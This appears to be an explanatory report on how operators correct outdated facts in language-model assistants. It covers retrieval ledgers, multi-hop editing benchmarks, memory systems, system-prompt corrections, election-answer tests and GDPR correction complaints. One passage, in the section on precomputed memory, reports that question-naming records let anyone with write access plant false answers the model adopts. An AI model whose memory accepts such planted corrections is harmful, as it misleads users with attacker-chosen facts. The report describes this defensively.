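**A change can also be implicit.** A notice that a ministry has absorbed the water agency implies that Ruiz is no longer its director, but it doesn't mention him or his post, so the rule finds no matching relation. On the benchmark *STALE* (2026), which tests implicit changes, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%, and most memory systems scored below 10%.

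### Retired facts and questions about the past

A search limited to active entries can't find Chen's retired entry, which contains the right answer to "Who was director in 2024?" Yadav kept the dates so that such questions could be answered, but did not test any. Without a further step, this question could fail, as similar ones did with plain retrieval in the earlier tests of dated facts.

The missing step is a date filter. The software works out which period the question is about and selects the entries whose "held from" and "held until" dates cover it. A question about 2024 returns Chen, and a question about today returns Ruiz. If the question gives no date, the software would use today's.

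ERASE records when each fact was true, but this helped only a little. With Mixtral, its accuracy on questions about the start of the news stream fell from 85.9% at that point to 64.8% after all the later articles arrived. Ordinary retrieval fell from 85.1% to 58.2%.

### Copies that retirement does not reach

A ledger controls only its own entries. If the assistant also searches the web, it may still find pages that name Chen, which the operator can't edit or retire. The operator's own systems may also hold copies, such as a staff briefing that summarises an old press release, or a saved conversation in which the assistant named Chen. A summary is especially easy to miss because it may combine Chen's name with ten facts that are still right.

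If each summary linked to the entries behind it, software could find the affected summaries when an entry closes. For web pages, the software could compare each retrieved passage with the ledger and add a note that Chen's term ended on 28 February 2026. No study described here tested such notes on live search results, but the earlier tests of end dates suggest the notes would help large models.

Precomputed memory is harder to correct. An operator creates it by saving the numbers a model computes while reading documents, so that the model doesn't have to reread them for every question. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) tested two forms on Llama 3.1 8B. A cache stores the model's keys and values for each token from a single reading. A cartridge is a smaller set trained to imitate the full cache. In a cache, the numbers for each token depend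 on all the tokens before it, so deleting the sentence about Chen would leave traces of it in the numbers for later tokens. Training also mixes facts together in a cartridge.

The operator can either place a correction beside the old memory or rebuild the memory. Shepard tested the first option on texts of 6,000 tokens, each with one outdated fact, and kept only questions that the model got wrong from the old text and right from a corrected one. On questions that required combining two facts, the model answered correctly about 34% of the time when given a single correction. With 512 updates, of which only one mattered, accuracy fell to 9%, or 23.5% if a search first selected the most relevant updates. Accuracy was higher on questions about a single fact, rising from about 63% with one update to about 80% with 32.

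With a single correction, the results were nearly the same whether the model reread the old text or used its cache. The difficulty therefore comes mostly from having the old account beside the correction, as it did with the numbered statements.

Wording made a much larger difference. These are the success rates for one correction on two-fact questions:

| Form of the correction | Right answers |
|---|---|
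| New value with a label, but no mention of the question | 10.6% |
| The revised fact alone | 44.4% |
| Prose that also states the question it answers | 92.9% |

An operator could use this by writing likely questions into the record, for example "Where did the water agency's director study?" But the model also adopted a false answer 87.7% of the time when the text named the question, so anyone who can add records in this form can largely control the answers. Shepard tested the wording with only one update at a time. Naming the question had the same benefit in a smaller check on Qwen3 8B.

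A cache can be rebuilt with one pass over the corrected documents, but rebuilding a cartridge takes more training. Shepard added 13 patient records to a cartridge one at a time. Training only on each new record took about one-fifteenth of the compute needed to start afresh, but the final cartridge was not measurably better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the earlier training data kept the quality close to that of a fresh start with about half the compute. Those updates added records rather than replacing facts, so an operator who reuses old training data after a correction should first remove the examples that name Chen.

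## Whether a correction reaches the facts that depend on it

Retiring or marking the old entry corrects the answer to "Who is the agency's director?", but other answers also depend on who the director is. When Luis Ruiz replaces Ana Chen, the right answer to "Where did the agency's director study?" changes too, although the correction record doesn't mention universities.

### One search for two facts

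To answer this question, a system needs to know that Ruiz is the director and where Ruiz studied. The question doesn't mention Chen or Ruiz, and the second fact is probably in a text about Ruiz that doesn't mention the agency, such as an old biography. A system that searches only once compares every text with the whole question. The scores below are invented but plausible.

| Text | What it shares with the question | Similarity |
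|---|---|---|
| An old profile: "Ana Chen, director of the water agency, studied at Northfield University" | The agency, the post and studying | 0.90 |
| The correction record about Ruiz | The agency and the post | 0.72 |
| A biography: "Luis Ruiz graduated from Eastbrook University" | Studying | 0.45 |

The closest match gives the wrong university, and the passage with the right one could rank below dozens of others about the agency. If the context contains only the profile and the record, the model can tell that Ruiz is the director but not where he studied. It may decline to answer, guess, or repeat the university from Chen's profile.

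Thede and colleagues measured this problem in WikiBigEdit, their collection of half a million corrections. They paired changed facts in which the answer to one was the subject of the other, and wrote questions that didn't name that shared item. For example, the podcast takes its name from the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so a question might ask which company makes the product the podcast is named after. The memory contained both facts, but the software retrieved only two entries per question, so it had to retrieve exactly those two.

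The search found the first of the two facts less than half the time and the second even less often. It found both in only 10% of cases. When it did, accuracy was about the same as with the first fact alone, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training in combining retrieved facts. The five models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so stronger models may well combine facts better. But a stronger model still can't use a text that the search missed, unless it searches again.

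### Splitting the question

An assistant can split the question into two searches. It first looks up who directs the agency, then searches for where that person, Luis Ruiz, studied. The second search contains his name, so it should match the biography.

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of questions whose answers depend on an edited fact. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the UK's prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. According to *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the questions follow chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and cover 37 kinds of relation. Most of the edits are invented, but a smaller set uses real changes. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each question, and a model gets credit if it answers any one of them correctly.

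The method published with the benchmark, MeLLo, would handle the question about the director in this way:

1. The model writes the first part of the question: "Who is the director of the water agency?"
2. It drafts an answer from its weights: "Ana Chen".
3. The software retrieves the stored correction closest to that part.
4. The model checks whether the correction contradicts the draft. In this case it does, so the model continues with "Luis Ruiz".
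5. The model writes the next part, "Where did Luis Ruiz study?", and repeats the process until it has a final answer.

If no stored correction is relevant to the second part, the model keeps its own draft. That works for famous people whose education the model learned about in training, but it would not work for Ruiz. The operator should therefore let the later searches cover the whole archive, not just the corrections.

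Splitting a question also gives the assistant more chances to fail. At the earlier illustrative rates, it names Ruiz about 75% of the time. If it also finds and uses the fact about his education 75% of the time, it gives the right university in about 56% of cases. With four such steps, it would succeed in about 32% of cases.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, describe another way that splitting a question can fail, which they call edit skipping. Suppose the store contains a correction about who is president of the United States, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. If the model first asks "Who is the First Lady?", that question may not match the correction, and the model answers from its weights. Edit skipping can also happen when the model splits a question too finely. In one test, an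 invented correction placed Los Angeles in Asia, but the model asked which state the city was in and so missed the correction.

IRAKE searches for relevant corrections before it splits a question into smaller ones. It retrieves the three corrections closest to the whole question and has the model pick the most relevant. To guide the split, it then shows the model the question that this correction answers, such as "Who is the president of the United States?" It leaves out the new fact itself, because a fact that contradicts the model's knowledge could disrupt its reasoning. IRAKE also gives the model a worked example of how to split a similar question. If the guided split leads to no correction, IRAKE tries again without guidance.

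The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 2,002 MQuAKE cases. The first column of figures shows accuracy with only one case's corrections in place, and the second with every case's. The last column shows how often the model also got every intermediate step right. For the first three methods, which change the weights, the model was prompted to reason step by step. PokeMQA, like SERAC, uses a separate classifier to decide whether a correction applies.

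| Method | One case's corrections | All corrections | All corrections, every step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.2% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| ROME | 15.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| MEMIT | 18.0% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| MeLLo | 36.6% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| PokeMQA | 48.2% | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| IRAKE | 65.3% | 55.2% | 44.8% |

With all the corrections in place, MeLLo produced about half of its right answers through a wrong chain of steps. IRAKE's accuracy with all corrections fell from 55.2% to 42.1% when it ran without guidance from them. IRAKE does more work per case and took an average of 14.6 seconds, compared with 7.2 for MeLLo. The task was still difficult with a different answering model, GPT-4o-mini, with which IRAKE scored 46.8% and MeLLo 17.2%.

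### Faults in the MQuAKE data

Many papers test their methods on a 3,000-case version of MQuAKE, which contains serious errors. Zhong and colleagues found that when all its corrections are in place, 998 cases have a reference answer that another case's correction has made wrong, so a system that applies every correction properly loses credit. In 672 cases, all three versions of the question leave out necessary information. For example, one case should ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but its questions ask about Mohler's own religion. Some corrections also contradict each other. One names Nintendo as the maker of the Ford Mustang, and another names Fiat.

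*DeepEdit* (2024) had already found and removed the 998 conflicting cases, leaving the 2,002-case set in the table above. That set still contains the incomplete questions, so even a perfect method might not score 100%.

Faults in the test data can hide how well a good method works. Zhong and colleagues installed the corrections for 1,000 of the 3,000 cases, then tested MeLLo and their own method, GWalk, with Vicuna 7B, an older open model. In the original data, those corrections can change the right answers to 1,772 of the other 2,000 cases. Repairing the data raised GWalk's score from 36.1% to 57.4% but barely affected MeLLo's, which went from 14.4% to 14.6%.

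GWalk stores each correction as a triple (subject, relation, object) and breaks the question into a starting subject and a list of relations. If the question is where the water agency's director studied, the subject is the agency and the relations are "director" and "place of study". GWalk looks for a stored correction that matches both the subject and the first relation. If it finds one, it uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the model's. That answer becomes the subject for the next relation. Requiring both the subject and the relation to match keeps out many irrelevant corrections.

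Some high scores on MQuAKE may not carry over to other data. PokeMQA trains its components on MQuAKE cases that share relations with the test cases. On a repaired set of about 6,300 cases, again with Vicuna, it answered 30.8% of the edited cases in the training split correctly but only 3.3% of those in the test split. GWalk's accuracy was also lower on the test split, but the drop was much smaller, from 62.1% to 44.6%. IRAKE uses PokeMQA's retrieval components and takes its worked examples from MQuAKE's training cases, so its results could overstate how well it would work for an operator with different kinds of facts.

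### Do weight edits or fine-tuning do better?

Weight edits and fine-tuning don't require a search for the relevant correction, but in the MQuAKE tests they did worse than retrieval that splits the question into subquestions, even when the model had only one case's corrections in place.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, made a broader comparison with a benchmark called RippleEdits. It contains 4,000 edits, half of them real changes from Wikidata and half invented. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, its six kinds of test are:

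- **Logical consequences:** the new sibling should now have Prince as a sibling.
- **Facts about the new answer:** the professions of Prince's siblings should include the new sibling's.
- **Questions that lead to the edited fact:** the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change, because Prince founded it.
- **Other names:** "Prince Roger Nelson" should have the same siblings as "Prince".
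- **Other right answers:** Prince's existing siblings should remain.
- **Unaffected facts:** his mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which change a model's weights, with simply putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They supplied the correct fact by hand each time, so the results show what a model does with a correction when retrieval has already found it. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit.

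The weight edits averaged between 38% and 66% across the tests. The prompt beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX 20B. For recent facts about the new answer, however, the prompt scored 74.8% on LLaMA, where ROME scored 47.8%, but only 29.0% on GPT-NeoX, where ROME scored 54.3%. GPT-3, tested only with the prompt, answered all of these questions correctly but only 33.3% of those about logical consequences.

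The two methods also failed differently. In a sample of 200 LLaMA failures, 71% of the prompt's failures were abstentions, such as "unknown", compared with 45% of ROME's. ROME more often produced a wrong name or unrelated text. For a member of the public asking about the water agency, an abstention is usually less harmful than an answer naming the wrong university.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) offers a partial explanation for the weakness of weight edits. When a question names its subject, the model retrieves the fact from its shallower layers, which the usual editing methods change. If the model must first work out the subject, it uses deeper layers, which still hold the old fact. An edit about the water agency might therefore work when the question names the agency but fail on "Who directs the agency that supplies the harbour?"

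After many updates on WikiBigEdit, LoRA fine-tuning's accuracy on two-step questions fell to the original level or below. Averaging the old and new weights made the results steadier. Retrieval with a single search also stayed near the original level, so neither method handled these questions well. In the earlier tests of dated facts with Llama 3.1 8B, repeated searching did better than either method on questions that combined several subjects, and Chronos did better still.

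### When nobody mentions the consequence

A correction can also make a seemingly unrelated stored note wrong. Suppose the assistant's memory contains a note to address permit applications to Ana Chen. The record about Ruiz doesn't mention permits, but the note is now out of date.

*STALE*, the benchmark of implicit changes published in May 2026, tests whether models notice such consequences. Each of its 400 scenarios places two remarks by a user in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. The later remark invalidates the earlier one without saying so, in one of two ways:

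- **Co-referential conflict:** both remarks concern the same attribute. A user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- **Propagated conflict:** the later remark changes something else, and the consequence follows from it. A user who cycles to work later mentions breaking a leg.

The benchmark has three prompts for each scenario. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second tests premise resistance by assuming the old belief, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change, such as a request for a commute plan for the week. Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of right answers for co-referential conflicts, then for propagated ones.

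| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| LightMem (memory software) | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

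Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing systems, recognised 92% of the co-referential changes when asked directly, but resisted the outdated premise in only 30% of them when a request assumed it. The same weakness could affect the water agency's assistant. If a user asks it to "draft a permit application to Director Chen", it may address the letter to Chen even if it answers direct questions about Ruiz correctly.

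Better search would not fix most of these errors. LightMem retrieved the later remark for 77.5% of the requests with an outdated premise but still failed on 99% of them. Earlier, when the remark arrived, LightMem had found the outdated memory among the three closest entries 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Unlike these scenarios, an operator's correction states the main change openly and leaves only the consequences implicit, so the propagated conflicts are the closer comparison. Some of them rest on loose inferences. One scenario treats a bark scorpion in the user's boot, driven indoors by dry heat, as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, although the user could be travelling. The scores are also for models from early 2026 and before, and newer ones may do better.

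### Recording what depends on what

CUPMem, the last system in the table, comes from the same paper as the benchmark. It runs on GPT-4o-mini and does most of its processing when new information arrives. It first extracts what has changed, then searches for affected memories under the same topic and related ones. News of a move, for example, also leads it to check memories about commuting. The model then keeps, retires or replaces each memory found, or marks the current value as unknown. At answer time, the system treats only active memories as current and rejects requests that assume a retired memory still holds.

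CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from resisting outdated premises. It did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so retiring the right memories did not guarantee a suitable answer. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Its search for related memories also relies on a fixed list of topics, and an operator would have to write a similar list for the agency's own subjects.

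A system can instead store the links between individual memories. AI researchers developed this idea in the 1970s and 1980s as truth maintenance, in which software records the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when a reason fails. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply it to the memories of language-model assistants. For the water agency, the links could have these effects:

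| Stored memory | Link | Status after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Chen is the director | The correction replaces it | Superseded |
| Permit applications go to Ana Chen | The first memory supports it | Needs verification |
| A template letter begins "Dear Ms Chen" | It uses the second memory | Historical only |
| Ana Chen sits on the flood committee | None | Active |

The committee entry stays active even though it also names Chen. Software that retired memories by similarity might have removed it. PACMI keeps the text of every memory and adjusts each one's search score according to its status. For questions about the present, it adds 0.12 to the scores of active memories and 0.04 to those that need verification, and subtracts 0.10 from historical ones and 0.22 from superseded ones. Before the model answers, PACMI also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does,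 PACMI adds both the old and current facts to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 updates, with DeepSeek V4 Pro writing the answers. PACMI made 3 errors. The best alternative, which linked related notes without tracking whether they were still valid, made 29. All the errors by both systems were on the 100 questions with an outdated premise.

The links contributed less than the premise check. Without the check, errors on the 100 questions with an outdated premise rose from 3 to 50. When PACMI stopped following the links, errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). But each case had only six old memories, and the new fact was usually among the five texts retrieved for the model. The links could matter more in a large store, where retrieval might return a dependent note without the correction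 that makes it outdated.

The benchmark supplied all the links, but in a real store a person or program has to create them, which is the hardest part of the job. A missing link would leave the note about permits active, and a wrong one could lower a good note's ranking. Wang and colleagues did not test links that a model had extracted from text.

PACMI also needs extra model calls, one for each update and up to one for each question. It made 400 extra calls on the benchmark, compared with 100 for the alternatives that also updated their memories. An assistant that receives one correction and 10,000 questions a day could need 10,001 extra calls. Wang and colleagues suggest running the premise check only when the search returns a memory that is no longer active, which would avoid the check for most questions unrelated to a correction.

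An operator with a small store can do part of this work by hand. Before saving the record about Ruiz, the operator can search for every note that names Chen, revise those that depend on her being director, and add a record of where Ruiz studied. Some notes, such as "The director answers questions in Portuguese", may mention the post but not Chen, so the operator should also search for "director".

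## How corrections work in assistants used by the public

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and other public assistants also correct facts without changing the weights. They store these corrections in several places, and where a correction is stored determines who can write it and whose answers it changes.

### Facts in the system prompt

A system prompt is text that the operator puts before the user's first message in every conversation. A fact in it works like a pinned correction, because no search is needed to find it. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, these prompts supply up-to-date information such as the current date. A model needs the current date to apply an end date correctly.

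The November 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 included a short block about the 2024 US presidential election. It stated that Donald Trump had defeated Kamala Harris and taken office on 20 January 2025, and instructed the model to mention this only when relevant. The model's reliable knowledge ended in January 2025, so its training data probably contained little about the new presidency.

The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 still included the block on 5 February 2026. Twelve days later, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had reliable knowledge up to August 2025, omitted it, as did the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April. The newer models had most likely learned the result in training. A correction can therefore become unnecessary even though the fact in it is still true.

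Another entry has lasted longer. Since at least February 2026, Claude's prompts have directed people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA's, which is permanently disconnected. A new model may still need this correction if old web pages continue to list the disconnected line.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains an entry much like the correction records recommended earlier. It states that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The entry links to the company's statement and says that Claude knows of these events only from the entry itself. It also tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search, which can reveal that the entry is out of date.

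Claude has only general instructions for most facts, which have no entry of their own. Under the Opus 4.7 prompt, the model is supposed to give its most recent information about matters such as who holds an office, warn that this may be outdated, and suggest a web search. It is also supposed to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after January 2026 when it can't search. A model that followed these instructions would name Ana Chen with a warning. If the user replied that Luis Ruiz took over in March, the model would neither agree nor disagree. The user would know to check the answer but wouldn't get the right name from the model.

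Only Anthropic can edit this prompt, and an entry can affect everyone who uses the apps. A user who notices an error can press a "thumbs down" button, which sends feedback to the company but doesn't add a correction. The software developer Simon Willison found that Anthropic hasn't published important parts of the prompt, including instructions for memory and web search. Part of his evidence was Claude's description of its own context, which may not be fully accurate.

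### Curated sources and user memory

A system prompt has no room for facts that differ from town to town. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) points out that the United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions. Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, supplies voting information to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that they need such a supplier.

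OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two curated sources for ChatGPT. Democracy Works provides information on registration, voting locations and other logistics, which ChatGPT displays when people ask about them. The Associated Press provides live vote counts on election night. Anthropic shows Claude users a banner directing them to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. In each case, the supplier maintains the facts and the AI company decides when users see them.

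Other companies restrict the assistant's sources or check its claims. Amazon told The Washington Post that its assistant Alexa is designed to answer election questions from established sources, such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia. Google told the newspaper that its AI Mode automatically compares generated claims with trusted data.

A business that runs its own assistant can use the same methods on a smaller scale. Its administrators can write an approved answer to an expected question, or rank chosen sources higher in the search. For the water agency, an approved answer would work for the question about who the director is, but the administrators would have to write another for the question about 2024.

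User memory is the narrowest of these places to store a correction. Users can let Claude generate memory from their chat history and search past chats, and they can write down standing preferences. If a user tells the assistant about Ruiz's appointment, it may draw on that in a later conversation with them, but it would still give other users Chen's name.

| Place | Who can write the correction | Whose answers it can change |
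|---|---|---|
| The AI company's system prompt | The AI company | Everyone who uses the company's apps |
| A curated source | The supplier, for topics the company selects | People who ask about those topics in that product |
| A business's own prompt or store | The business's administrators | People who use that business's assistant |
| User memory | The user, or software that reads the user's chats | That user |

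### Corrections do not travel with the model

A company that builds a product on Claude uses the API, which lets its software send text to the model and receive the answer. Anthropic says that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to the API. An operator who builds the water agency's assistant this way gets the same weights without the helpline entry or the notice about export controls. The operator has to write a new system prompt and add any corrections the assistant needs.

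Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude's website, where the system prompt contained safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The test measured behaviour rather than factual accuracy, but a factual correction in the website's prompt would also be missing from the API.

Within one app, the model that answers may not be the one the user chose. According to the Opus 5 prompt, safeguards redirect some questions from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, on average in less than 5% of sessions. An operator who uses separate prompts for the two models therefore has to add a correction to both.

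In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle, since a test through an API can miss corrections that ordinary users would get. But if missing safeguards had caused most of Claude's errors, the web interface should have done clearly better, and it did not. One possible reason is that a banner or link appears beside the answer and leaves its text unchanged. A user who follows the link gets the right information, but a test that scores only the text still counts the error.

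### What outside tests find

Several other tests show wrong or outdated answers reaching the public. Some show more clearly than others whether the search failed or the model misused the retrieved text.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots, using addresses in every US county. Of the more than 3,000 guides the newspaper analysed, 48% did not name the address's congressional district. The rest named the wrong district 22% of the time, so about 11% of all guides named the wrong district and 41% named the right one. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, mainly because they usually named no district.

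Both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced partnerships with Democracy Works, but these did not prevent significant errors. One reason may be that the partnerships didn't cover the newspaper's questions. OpenAI describes its partnership as covering how and where to vote, while the newspaper asked which races and candidates were on the ballot.

The reporters traced some errors to particular websites. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT's search found a small site that put the county in the wrong district, and ChatGPT cited the site and repeated its mistake. The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner fixed the error after learning of it. Other errors could not be traced this way. In October, Google AI Mode still described Steny Hoyer as a candidate in Maryland, although he had announced his retirement in January. The answer alone doesn't show whether the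 search failed to retrieve the news or the model failed to use it.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that 29% of chatb's answers to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. About 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter, with outdated and inaccurate answers contributing about equally. Two answers from the chatbot Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. The percentages describe the answers users received, and don't separate failures to retrieve a text from failures to use it.

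The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages, and journalists rated more than 3,000 answers. The EBU reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information and invented details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study.

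These journalists could compare an answer with any article it cited. If the article was right and the answer misreported it, the model had failed to use a text it had found. But a reviewer can't see pages the search fetched but the model didn't cite, so when an answer lacks the right source, the search may have missed it or the model may not have used it. The 20% also covers every kind of major inaccuracy, so it isn't an estimate of how often published corrections fail.

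Retracted scientific papers are a closer test, because a journal has publicly withdrawn the claim. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. They asked 30 times for each paper, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, and the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and an assistant that searches the web might do better. The study does not establish whether the model had ever seen the retraction notices.

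Full Fact found that chatbots repeated false claims even after the charity had published its checks, which leaves the same question open. A tester can narrow it down by pasting the official page into the chat and asking again, much as the researchers did in the earlier study of web search. If the answer is still wrong, better search alone would not have corrected it.

### The right to have false personal data corrected

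The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data, including statements about people, accurate and up to date (Article 5). People can ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from (Article 15), and can have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16). The Austrian privacy group noyb relies on these articles in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, its April 2024 announcement of a complaint against OpenAI.

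ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company told him this was impossible. noyb added that OpenAI could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

Blocking withholds an answer, while correcting replaces it with the right one. If the water agency's operator blocked every answer that contained "Ana Chen", the assistant would stop naming her as the current director. But it would also withhold the right answer about 2024, and it still wouldn't tell anyone about Ruiz. Amazon made a similar choice after The Washington Post's test when it paused Alexa's voter guides, which immediately stopped both the false answers and the right ones.

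In an earlier case that also involved a block, the lawyer Maciej Gawronski filed a complaint with Poland's data protection authority in August 2023 on behalf of the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik (Gawronski, 2023, *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*). The complaint cited the rights of access and rectification, among others. Olejnik writes that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking the generation of data about him, which he calls an obvious misunderstanding.

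Withholding a single detail is sometimes better than correcting it. A company that used a stored record to correct an invented birthday would have to keep the real one and give it to anyone who asked. A private person may prefer the assistant to say that it doesn't know. An instruction to say this only about the birthday leaves the assistant's other answers about the person intact, while blocking the name would prevent them.

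The third case is a correction by retrieval. When a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, such as his home town. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI has since updated its model, but that the group noyb still objects. The update let ChatGPT search the web when someone asked about a person, and it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The group argues that the false information may still be in the model itself.

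noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, which would change its weights, so that it no longer produces inaccurate results. The case therefore raises the question of whether retrieving the right answer is enough if the model might still give the false one with search turned off. Fine-tuning wouldn't completely settle the matter either, because only testing can show what a model has learned.

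noyb's case records show no decision yet on either of its complaints. The Norwegian complaint, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead authority, was still pending about 20 months after noyb filed it. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the Austrian complaint, shows that the Irish commission passed that case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The case was still pending near the end of that year.

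### Keeping a store of corrections in order

An operator can learn more than an outside tester because the operator's software can record what happened at each stage. A useful log lists, for each answer, the question, the time, the model's version, whether a search ran, which texts it returned and which of them reached the context. If a user complains that the assistant named Chen, the log shows whether the record about Ruiz was missing from the context or the model didn't use it. Because the logs contain users' questions, the operator needs to limit who can read them and how long they are kept.

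Each record should name the person responsible for it and the source that supports it. One person can propose the correction about Ruiz, and another can check it against the notice of appointment before it goes live. Anyone who can write to the store could plant a false correction, so the operator should restrict write access and keep a history of every change.

Claude's election block suggests that a correction may become unnecessary when the model changes, so the record can list the model it was written for as well as a date for checking that Ruiz is still the director. When the operator moves to a new model, they can test it without the record to see whether it still names Chen as the director. If it doesn't, the operator can archive the record or keep it as a precaution.

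An operator who switches to a new retriever has to compute new embeddings for every record, because embeddings from different networks aren't comparable. The operator also has to check the matching threshold, which may no longer be right. A question that scored 0.84 against a record with the old network might score 0.70 with the new one, and with a threshold of 0.80, the system would no longer retrieve that record.

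Changes unrelated to a stored fact can also affect its correction. *AI and Elections*, States United's study of answers to voters' questions, reports that Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. The change was uneven and seemed more pronounced for election questions. A correction that had worked in a written summary might not appear in a list of links. The operator of a product built on someone else's assistant should therefore run the tests on a schedule as well as after known changes.

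One round of the five test questions isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If it fails a question with probability f each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the operator needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − f)

That means 29 runs of the question for a failure rate of 10%, and 149 for 2%. The runs should use the same app or interface as the public, with the same system prompt and search settings. Each should start in a new conversation so that an earlier answer about Ruiz can't improve the next one.
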